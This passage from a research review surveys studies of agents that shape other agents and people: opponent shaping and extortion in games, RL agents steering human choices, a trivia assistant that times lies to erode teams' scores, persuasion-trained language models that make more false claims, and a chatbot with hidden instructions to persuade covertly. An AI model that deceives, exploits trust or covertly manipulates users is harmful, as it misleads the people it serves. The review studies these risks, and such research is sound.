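None of those targets could shape the influencer in return. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can shape each other. They trained small networks that, like language models, adapt to events so far. Each agent played half of its prisoner's dilemma games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. It had to work out which kind of opponent it was facing using only the other player's moves.

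To find out why the agents ended up cooperating, Weis and colleagues split the training into steps. They first trained an agent against only the fixed strategies, and it learned to adapt to each one within a single game. They then froze its network and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When they trained two such extortioners against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and over time both became cooperative. Agents that never met the fixed strategies, or that knew from the start who they were facing, ended up defecting.

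Like the frozen agent, language models adapt without further training, by responding to what they read during a conversation. Other agents may therefore still be able to shape a model after its developer has stopped training it and released it.

Two agents that try to steer each other can also do each other a lot of damage. A LOLA agent assumes the other player is a naive learner it can steer, which *COLA* (2022) links to "arrogant" behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested LOLA on a version of chicken in which each driver loses 100 points in a crash. LOLA tended to drive straight on to make the other player swerve. This worked on naive learners, but when two LOLA agents played each other, they lost an average of about 86 points each.

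A newer method makes reciprocity more explicit. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, start from an action's advantage, which is how much better it is for an agent than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage at time t, A¹ₜ, with

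A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

The sum runs over the agent's advantages at earlier times k, A²ₜ is the other player's current advantage, β sets the strength of the effect, and γ, which is below 1, gives distant events less weight. The agent favours actions that help the other player when the sum is positive, meaning things have gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt the other player when it is negative.

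Suppose an action lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, and βγ is about 1. If the sum of past advantages is 2, the action scores −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and training makes it more likely. If the sum is −2, it scores −7 and becomes less likely. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update has a similar form. Their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, without LOLA's computationally demanding cross term. But the method assumes that agents choose actions in proportion to how much reward those actions bring, and training requires an estimate of the other player's advantages.

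Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied Advantage Alignment to a model with 7 billion parameters and let the players write freely. In one game, two players divide coins over several rounds. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and give the coins to whoever values them more.

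Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy. They were honest about their hands but demanded all the coins, and when paired with each other they earned 27.5 points each per round. Pairs trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6 each. Models trained this way lost only slightly to greedy opponents, 26.2 points to 30.0, and took moderate advantage of agents that always cooperated.

Piche and colleagues then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new agent against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. The agent learned to exploit the larger model, partly by lying about the rules. For example, when it held scissors and the larger model held rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment model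 learned to cooperate, because that model retaliated against greedy play.

Free language therefore gave a trained agent new ways to exploit a target. Reciprocity still worked as a defence, but it is not yet reliable. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and training broke down in all three runs with a model from another family. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the original method for *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, but it failed their checks and they left it out of their comparison.

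Lee and colleagues' agent, published in November 2026, both cooperated and exploited, depending on its opponent. They used trial and error, rather than hand design, to find the learning rule that earned an agent the most over its lifetime. The agent didn't need to see its opponent's policy or rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, it got a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds by the end while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. When it played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

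Lee and colleagues' results don't establish that selfish agents will exploit the weak and cooperate with their equals. When the agent trained against copies of itself, they scored each copy by the average of both copies' results, which gave it a pro-social objective in those games only. When it played chicken against other shaping methods without that objective, neither side gave way and they mostly crashed.

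### How much can a learner lose?

A target's designer may be unable to change the influencer's payoffs, but can choose how the target learns. One way to judge a learning method is by its regret, meaning how much better the learner could have done in hindsight. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews two versions of regret.

*Ordinary regret* compares the learner's total with what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round:

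regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ)

Here aₜ is the action the learner took in round t, and uₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in that round. *Swap regret* compares the learner's total with what it would have earned under the best rule for replacing its actions, such as "whenever I played C, play B instead":

swap regret = max_π Σ [uₜ(π(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)]

The rule π can give a different replacement for each action. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other player does. A no-swap-regret learner meets the same standard for swap regret, which is harder to achieve.

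Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, an influencer can get almost its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. This value is the highest average score it could get by announcing a fixed mix of moves and letting the other player choose its best reply. The influencer can't get noticeably more if the learner also has no swap regret or has only two actions, or if the players' points always add up to the same total.

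But many common no-regret methods mostly pick whichever action has the best record so far. Deng and colleagues prove that, in some games with three actions, an influencer can earn more than its Stackelberg value from any such learner. The following game shows how, with the influencer's points first in each cell:

| | Target plays A | Target plays B | Target plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Influencer plays X** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
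| **Influencer plays Y** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The influencer plays X for 50 rounds and then Y for 50 rounds. The target starts with A and keeps choosing the action that would have earned it the most so far. After 50 rounds, A leads with 5 points. Once the influencer switches to Y, A loses a point per round, so after five more rounds it is level with C at 0 and the target moves to C. B would now be the best choice in every round, but its total is so low that it doesn't get back to 0 until the game is over.

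The influencer earns 2 points in each of the last 45 rounds, or 90 in total. It could not have earned more than 0 with a fixed mix of moves. The target would choose C only if the influencer played X at least half the time, and then the influencer's losses from X would cancel out its gains from Y.

The target finishes with 0 points. Playing B or C throughout would also have earned 0, and playing A throughout would have earned −45, so its regret is zero. But if it had played B every time it played C, it would have earned 45 more points, so its swap regret is 45. A no-swap-regret learner would learn to replace C with B, and the influencer would then lose 2 points per round.

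*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. For any learner without it, there is some game in which an influencer can earn substantially more than its Stackelberg value. Learners can get this protection because, as Hartline describes, there is a standard way to turn any no-regret method into a no-swap-regret one. An influencer can still steer such a learner by committing to a strategy, and so earn its Stackelberg value. In one game in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), an influencer can find its best commitment much faster against a no-swap-regret learner than against one that follows past records.

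The protection can also keep the target from gaining the benefits of cooperation. Both kinds of regret are measured against what a different action would have earned if the influencer's moves had stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting would always have earned 1 point more than cooperating, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting almost all the time. No influencer could hold it down to 0.10 points per round, but a partner playing tit-for-tat couldn't raise it to 3 either. To learn to cooperate, the target has to consider how the other player will respond to its moves, which is also what an extortioner relies on it to do.

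## Can a trained agent steer people's choices?

The targets in those experiments were programs, and an influencer could practise on them for as long as it needed to. People are harder to practise on because they take seconds over each choice, they get bored, and nobody can look up their policies. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in a simple game. They trained an agent to influence the network, then tested the agent on real people. It changed people's choices in all three games they tried.

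### Practising on an imitation

The stand-in was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened. After each round, it took in the person's last choice, the resulting reward and what was on the screen, and predicted the next choice. It learned from records of people playing when nobody was trying to influence them. The networks that Dezfouli and colleagues fitted to people had only three to ten internal units.

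The researchers then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train an agent against it. The agent controlled what a game's designer normally would, such as which choices pay off, and its reward depended on how the network responded. Training ran for hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than anyone could run with human players. When the agent was later paired with a real person in the first and third games, the network no longer made choices. It only updated its summary after each of the person's choices, and the agent used that summary to decide what the person would see next.

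The network was trained only on ordinary play, so its predictions may be poor in the unusual situations the agent is meant to push people into. Dezfouli and colleagues kept the networks small partly for this reason.

### Two squares with equal rewards

In the first game, each participant chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant the choice had earned her a cent, and a sad face meant it hadn't. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would pay, if any, but the participant saw the result only for the square she picked. The agent's job was to get her to pick one particular square, say the left one, as often as possible.

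The agent had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 rounds, because it could otherwise have steered people easily by rewarding only the left square. Always picking the same square would therefore earn 25 cents, whichever square it was. The 157 participants, recruited online, still picked the agent's target square 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

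Simulations against the imitating network, which had learned from 484 earlier players, show how the agent steered choices. In one simulation, the agent first rewarded the left square many times in a row. Once the simulated player had settled on the left, the agent used up the right square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square, and it rewarded the left only occasionally to save rewards for later. If the player switched to the right, the agent soon began rewarding the left more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the left immediately after an unrewarded try on the right, so the agent placed a reward on the right just after they had switched back.

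The agent arranged which payouts the player would see, though every payout was real. It exploited the sensible habit of judging an option by its past payouts, so this fits the definition of manipulation as influence that exploits the target's reasoning. The players probably lost little, since neither square was better overall.

Reinforcement learning was not essential to the result, since a hand-written rule did about as well, but training an agent removes the need for a person to devise the strategy. The task came from *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which announced a public competition to design the most effective reward schedule. The competition tested its entries on 3,521 people, and the hand-written rule won. *Behind RaCaS*, by one of the rule's designers, explains that it rewarded the favoured option at predictable intervals that grew longer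 as the player kept choosing it, and broke the pattern when the player stopped. The designers had noticed that test players enjoyed feeling they had worked out the logic. Their rule reached 69.8%, while their best schedule fixed in advance reached about 64%, so reacting to the player seems to help.

Training needs data on the right kind of chooser. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an agent against a standard learning algorithm instead of the network that imitated people. That agent got the algorithm to pick the favoured square 73.4% of the time, but got the network to pick it only 58.1% of the time. The agent trained on the network got it to pick the favoured square 76.4% of the time. Dan and Loewenstein had found the same thing in simulation, where a schedule that adapted to the chooser's moves scored 70% when its designer had the right model of the chooser and 52% when the model was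 wrong.

The agent had much less control and information in the second game. Participants watched a series of 350 symbols and had to press the space bar for a common symbol but not for a rare one, which made up a tenth of the total. The agent could choose only when the rare symbols appeared, and it received no information about how any particular person was responding. The 139 participants whose symbols it ordered made an average of 11.7 errors, about 23% more than the average of 9.5 among people who saw the symbols in random order.

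The agent placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people's attention slips, but spread them out enough that people couldn't anticipate them. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the figures understate the agent's effect if it caused some people to make that many. An agent can evidently do some harm using the same schedule for everyone.

### A selfish agent and a fair one

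In the third game, people could lose money to the agent. The participant played an investor, and the agent played a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send any number of them to the trustee. The experimenter tripled whatever she sent. The trustee then returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount and kept the rest.

Suppose the investor invests 10 of her 20 units, which become 30. If the trustee returns 10, both players end the round with 20. The trustee couldn't return exactly a third in a single round, but it could come close on average over several.

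Dezfouli and colleagues trained two agents to play the trustee against the same network, which had learned to imitate 232 people whose trustee repaid at random. The agents differed only in their reward. The selfish agent's reward in each round was the amount it kept. The fair agent received only a penalty, in the last round, equal to the difference between the two players' total earnings.

The selfish agent, which played 209 people, started with high repayments and then cut them sharply. It returned nothing in the last round, when it had no future investment to lose. If an investor sent only about 4 units early on, it sometimes returned 75% to encourage her. These examples show why that is worth doing:

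| | Invested | After tripling | Returned | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **An equal split** | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| **Building trust** | 4 | 12 | 9 | 25 | 3 |
| **Using it** | 16 | 48 | 12 | 16 | 36 |

An investor who keeps everything has 20 units, so she gains by investing only if more than a third comes back. In the second case she gains 5 units and has reason to invest more. In the third she loses 4, and the trustee keeps twelve times as much as before.

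The fair agent, which played 155 people, also made generous repayments early on if the investor sent very little. An investor who sends fewer than 5 units still holds more than 15, while the trustee has less than 15 even if it returns nothing, so no repayment can make the two equal. The agent therefore had to persuade the investor to send more first. Later its repayments became proportional to what the investor sent, and people's investments rose over the ten rounds.

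Both agents met their goals. The selfish agent earned significantly more than the fair agent or a trustee that repaid at random, and the fair agent left a smaller gap between the players than either the selfish agent or the random trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues did not compare the agents with a cunning human trustee, so the results don't show that training produced unusual skill. But they do suggest that changing the reward formula can be enough to turn a helpful influencer into a harmful one, since both agents learned to win trust with early generosity and their rewards determined how they used that trust.

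Equal earnings are also a narrower goal than the investor's welfare. If she sends 5 of her 20 units and gets nothing back, both players have 15, so the fair agent incurs no penalty even though she lost 5 units by trusting it. If she sends all 20 and gets back half of the resulting 60, both have 30, and the penalty is again zero. The fair agent's repayments encouraged people to invest a lot, and they did better when they did so, but its reward did not directly count how much anyone earned.

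### Tactics that nobody demonstrated

Dezfouli and colleagues' agents could experiment on a simulated person. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to influence people from recordings, without experimenting on real or simulated people. They used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players share a kitchen, put ingredients in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it.

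The agent learned from 25 recordings of pairs of people playing. In 20 of them, both players followed the ordinary rules. In the other five, one player had the extra job of moving ingredients onto counters, and the partner didn't know. The agent then got a new goal, such as a double reward for any soup that its human partner delivered. None of the recordings showed a player passing a plate to get the other to deliver soup.

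The agent worked it out by combining pieces of different recordings. It estimated the value of each action as

value of an action = reward now + γ × value of what follows

where γ is slightly below 1. In some recordings, a player picked up a plate by mistake and left it on a counter. In others, a player who happened to be near a plate picked it up and served the soup. The second kind of recording gives a high value to situations in which the partner has a plate within reach. The formula passes that value back to the act of putting a plate there, even if no single recording contains both steps. The training method marked down actions that the recordings didn't support, which kept the agent from inventing tactics that had no basis in how people behave.

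Ten people then played with the trained agent. In one game, it left a plate beside its partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner dropped the onion she was carrying and plated the soup that was ready. On average, teams with the trained agent scored higher than teams with an agent that copied people.

In a second experiment, soups made only of tomatoes counted double. A new version of the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from her recent moves. If she seemed to be heading for the onions, it stood in her way, and once she turned towards the tomatoes, it returned to its own work. In each recording for this experiment, one player knew about the bonus and had reason to try to influence the other, who knew only that some information was missing. The blocking is therefore weaker evidence than the plate that the agent invented its own strategy.

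To test whether the agent was changing people's behaviour or just cooking better, Hong and colleagues paired it with a program that always fetched onions. The agent's advantage over the other methods disappeared. The researchers also note that its teams scored more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence, because a game starts with empty pots and no soup to deliver.

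Passing a plate looks like ordinary teamwork, but standing between someone and the onions is closer to coercion. The ordinary rules count every soup the same, so her behaviour was a mistake only by the agent's scoring. Hong and colleagues call such influence a "double-edged sword". An agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach, but one with the wrong objective, or a wrong picture of the situation, will make people worse at what they want to do. They cite recommender systems that have wasted people's time and contributed to polarisation, and they want agents to properly account for their own uncertainty. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) builds on the method to have robots steer people into situations where their actions reveal their goals.

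### Who is easiest to steer?

People can differ widely even when the average is 70%. George, Iyer and colleagues looked for such differences in *Attractor Inversion* (2026), returning to the two squares and the rare symbols. The networks they fitted to people's choices had only four internal units, few enough to see what each part was doing.

If such a network receives the same event repeatedly, its preference settles at a level called a fixed point. For repeated choices of one square without a reward, the fixed point was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 in play against a trained agent. These log-odds correspond to choosing a given option about 44% and 75% of the time. The fixed points for rewarded choices did not shift significantly. The agent seems to have mainly changed how people responded to unrewarded choices, which fits its tactic of rewarding the favoured square only occasionally.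 But a network fitted to play under an unusual reward schedule may also have learned features of the schedule, so part of the shift may not reflect a change in the people.

George and colleagues found that people's initial fixed points predicted how far the agent would move them. The correlation was −0.60, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation in how far people moved. They classed 36% of participants as resistant, and, perhaps surprisingly, these people had started out nearly indifferent between the options.

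Much of the correlation that George and colleagues report could be a statistical artefact if they measured susceptibility as the change from the starting point. Suppose you measure how strongly people lean towards an option on two occasions, and the two readings are unrelated. People with an extreme first reading will still tend to show the largest change, and a graph of the change against the first reading will have a slope of −1. George and colleagues report a slope of −0.86. A better test would measure a new group of people, write down the predictions and only then bring in the agent.

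They propose using the method to protect users. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's activity log and look for fixed points that had drifted outside the normal range. To establish that range, the auditor would need logs from people whom nobody was steering. But if susceptibility really is predictable, an influencer with the same logs could use those predictions to choose its targets.

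Susceptibility also depends on the situation. *When AI Persuades* (2026) examined misleading explanations attached to AI advice, and found that people trusted them less than honest ones on easy tasks but slightly more on hard tasks. People with more education resisted the misleading explanations better.

### Beyond small games

Donnellan (2021), writing for the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, described the 2020 findings as "quite abstract" and the situations as limited and unrealistic. Participants could lose at most 20 cents on a single choice, in the trust game, so they had little reason to think hard. They also had no other source of information. The agent in these games never faced people who could ask a friend, compare offers or put the decision off, as someone choosing a pension can.

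Many online choices are just as small, though. People decide what to watch next or whether to tap a notification many times a day, without much thought, and the experiments apply best to choices like these. A large platform also holds far more than the researchers' 484 records, can practise directly on its users, and is not obliged to reward both options equally. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025), which uses the same two-stage recipe to help people think, notes that some earlier work on regulating behaviour, such as the pacing of an online course, did train on thousands of participants.

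An experiment with trivia teams came somewhat closer to real decisions. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) put 75 students into teams of three and gave each team an AI assistant. In each of 25 rounds, the members answered a question, saw the assistant's answer, talked it over and divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever was right.

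For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, a planning program decided when it should lie, using a model of how people's trust changes. When the assistant lied, it backed the answer of the team's best player if that answer was wrong. The attack significantly lowered the scores of the 13 teams for which the program used a model fitted to data on people. For the other 12 teams, the program used a model based on psychological theory, and the drop in scores could have been chance. The study compared each team's scores with those from its own first ten rounds, so it doesn't separate the effect of well-timed lies from the effect of the assistant being wrong more often.

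The students learned to distrust the assistant and gave its answers fewer and fewer points, but only after it had done significant harm. Musaffar and colleagues think the attack would mostly fail outside the laboratory, because the program needs immediate feedback on who was correct. In a hospital or a court, finding that out may take months. The delay would make it harder for a lying assistant to plan, but also harder for the people working with it to notice the lies.

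## How much does training for persuasion add to a language model?

Training the lying trivia assistant required finding out quickly who had been right, but training a chatbot to change opinions requires only a record of how far each opinion moved, which a survey can supply within minutes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected tens of thousands of these records and used them to make language models more persuasive. The training made weak models considerably more persuasive but added little to strong ones.

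Their three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a site that pays research participants. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. Those in the test groups then talked to one of 19 language models, instructed to argue for a particular stance, and rated the statements again. They could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A model's effect is the difference between its group's average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the control group ends at 50 and the model's group at 59, the effect is 9 points.

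People who talked to GPT-4.5 changed their views about 50% more than people who read a 200-word message it had written. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, the effect was still 36% to 42% of its original size.

### Copying conversations and choosing replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two training methods on open models, which anyone can download and retrain. In one, imitation, they took about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from their first experiment and trained the models to produce similar ones. This added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. One possible reason is that some dialogues looked persuasive only because the participant was easy to persuade, so they contained little worth copying.

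The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations covering 707 issues. It read a conversation so far and predicted how much the participant's opinion would change. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection did not train the persuading model, but it raised the open models' effect by 2.32 points, from 7.3.

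The gain depends on how much the drafts differ. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical draft. That is a small improvement if the drafts are much alike. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the method added so little to commercial models because those models' replies vary less.

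The table compares these gains with those from other changes. The starting effects differ because each comparison used different models and conversations.

| Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, open models | about 7 | 0.26 |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
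| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.50 |

Personalisation added little persuasiveness, even when the models knew a participant's age, politics and reasons for her opinion. The largest gain in persuasiveness came from changes OpenAI made between two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size. Outsiders could not see what those changes were, and the gain may have been a side effect of training for something else.

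An open model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9 when the reward model chose its replies, matching the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with few resources could use this method to get around the safeguards on commercial models. But they made the reward model by training a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service. Anyone trying to avoid OpenAI would need a different reward model and the conversations to train it.

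### More claims, and more false ones

The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence. Telling the model to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views at length before arguing, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. With the reward model, the open models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about a seventh of the 2.32-point gain. It isn't clear what else the reward model was selecting for.

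Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to use facts lowered the newer GPT-4o's share from 78% to 62%, and that model was already much less accurate than the older version. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but did not make the models noticeably more persuasive.

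Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instruction and personalisation. These moved participants by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. In these conversations the models made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. This works out to roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

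The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told a large open model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

### Practising on a simulated listener

Paying people for every practice conversation is expensive, so other researchers train persuaders against simulated listeners, much as Dezfouli and colleagues trained their agent against an imitation of human players. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 billion parameters to persuade another language model.

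After each exchange, the listener rates its agreement with a claim from 0 to 4. It also rates its agreement with the opposite claim, because language models sometimes agree with both. The two ratings give an agreement score between 0 and 1:

S = 0.5 + (rating of claim − rating of opposite) / 8

When a message raises S, its main reward is the rise as a share of the largest rise possible:

reward = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before)

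When S falls, the reward is the change in S divided by its previous value, which gives a negative number. Suppose the listener starts by rating the claim 1 and its opposite 3, so S is 0.25. A message that brings both ratings to 2 raises S to 0.5 and gets a reward of 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. An equal rise from 0.75 to 1 would get a reward of 1, because Han and colleagues consider it harder to win over someone who already mostly agrees. Like the car salesman's commission, this reward depends on a particular outcome, whether or not the message is true or good for the listener.

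In the full method, the persuader also lists three likely objections, and a small separate network estimates how strongly the listener holds each one. The table shows how far one persuader raised the agreement score, in percentage points, over three messages:

| Listener | Before training | Reinforcement learning only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
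| Llama 3.1 (new) | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 (new) | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

Against Phi-4, reinforcement learning alone made the persuader worse, and the full method barely improved on the untrained model. A second persuader, built from a different model, improved against all three listeners. Imitating successful dialogues added less than 1 point on average for either persuader, about as little as it had with people. Han and colleagues' best models outperformed GPT-4o in these tests, but *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a similar small model still trailed the leading models after training.

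These results don't establish that the persuaders would persuade people. Han and colleagues had human experts read 100 conversations and judge the listener's final opinion, and their answers matched the listener's own rating 78% of the time. This shows that the experts could usually tell what the listener thought, but not that the same arguments would have changed the experts' own minds.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this more directly with posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. The forum also supplied ToMAP's training topics. Eight language models played the poster and judged the same replies. Their agreement with the real posters was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People responded to new ideas and confident wording, while the models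 preferred replies that stayed close to the original post.

The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. A persuader could therefore learn what persuades language models in general without learning what persuades people. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that its trained persuader worked on listener models it had not encountered in training, but this doesn't show whether it would work on a person.

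A simulated listener can also be harder to persuade than people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model showed no ability to persuade a rational program when it had to infer the program's information and preferences. It did persuade people who were playing assigned roles, perhaps because they were more cooperative.

### Expert persuaders against untrained models

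The leading models have become so persuasive that extra training may matter less. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models without giving them any persuasion training. For political issues, they simply told the models to provide information. They compared the models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

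The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching helped the debaters only slightly, even though they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written instead. Professional canvassers also did worse than the models, at 6.9 points. In a separate test, canvassers persuaded people to give an average of 7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, while Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded them to give 21 pence more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found that current models are more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

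The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much the models can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

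Most of the effect faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

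### Information or manipulation?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by its use of deception, as the trickery view does. By this definition, a model that argues from true, relevant facts is persuading. The models in these experiments mixed true claims with false ones, so whether they manipulated people depends largely on whether people could tell the claims apart.

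In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes of opinion.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Either would be ordinary persuasion if the claims were true. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A model that persuades people this way exploits a shortcut in their reasoning, which would be manipulation even if every claim were true. The data don't show which explanation is right.

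Klenk's definition of manipulation as careless influence applies more clearly to the 2025 reward model. The model selected replies only for their predicted effect on opinion, whether or not they gave the participant a good reason to change her mind, so by this definition even a sound argument it selected was manipulative.

Requiring models to be accurate can reduce the risk of manipulation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after hearing the case for a conspiracy than after hearing the case against. Models told to give only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies. But accurate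 information can still mislead people, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor who never lies but still gets 30 innocent people convicted.

### What paid volunteers can show

These experiments assigned people to models and instructions at random, so they give good evidence about which are more persuasive. Some of the effect was still there months later, so participants weren't just being polite to the researchers. But participants were paid, which ensured that the conversations took place. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a message has to reach people as well as convince them, and a paid conversation tests only whether it convinces them.

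Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, the researchers gave some users a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other users kept the ordinary version for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

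Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 points with the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the site. Velez and colleagues estimate that the messages also had little effect on the people who did receive them, moving them by only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

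The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately but measured the covert effect when some of the messages were weeks old. If the open conversation's effect fell to 40% of its initial size within a month, as GPT-4o's roughly did in 2025, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the covert effect.

Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder or more often would probably have more effect, but would be easier to catch. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not shown up in the real world, though successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect.

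Velez and colleagues probably made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be by paying people to have at least ten conversations a week and choosing an issue on which few Americans have firm views. Other features of the experiment may have made it harder. Participants knew they might meet persuasive material, and the chatbot had hidden instructions to be restrained. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, so the results don't show what a model trained for covert persuasion could do.

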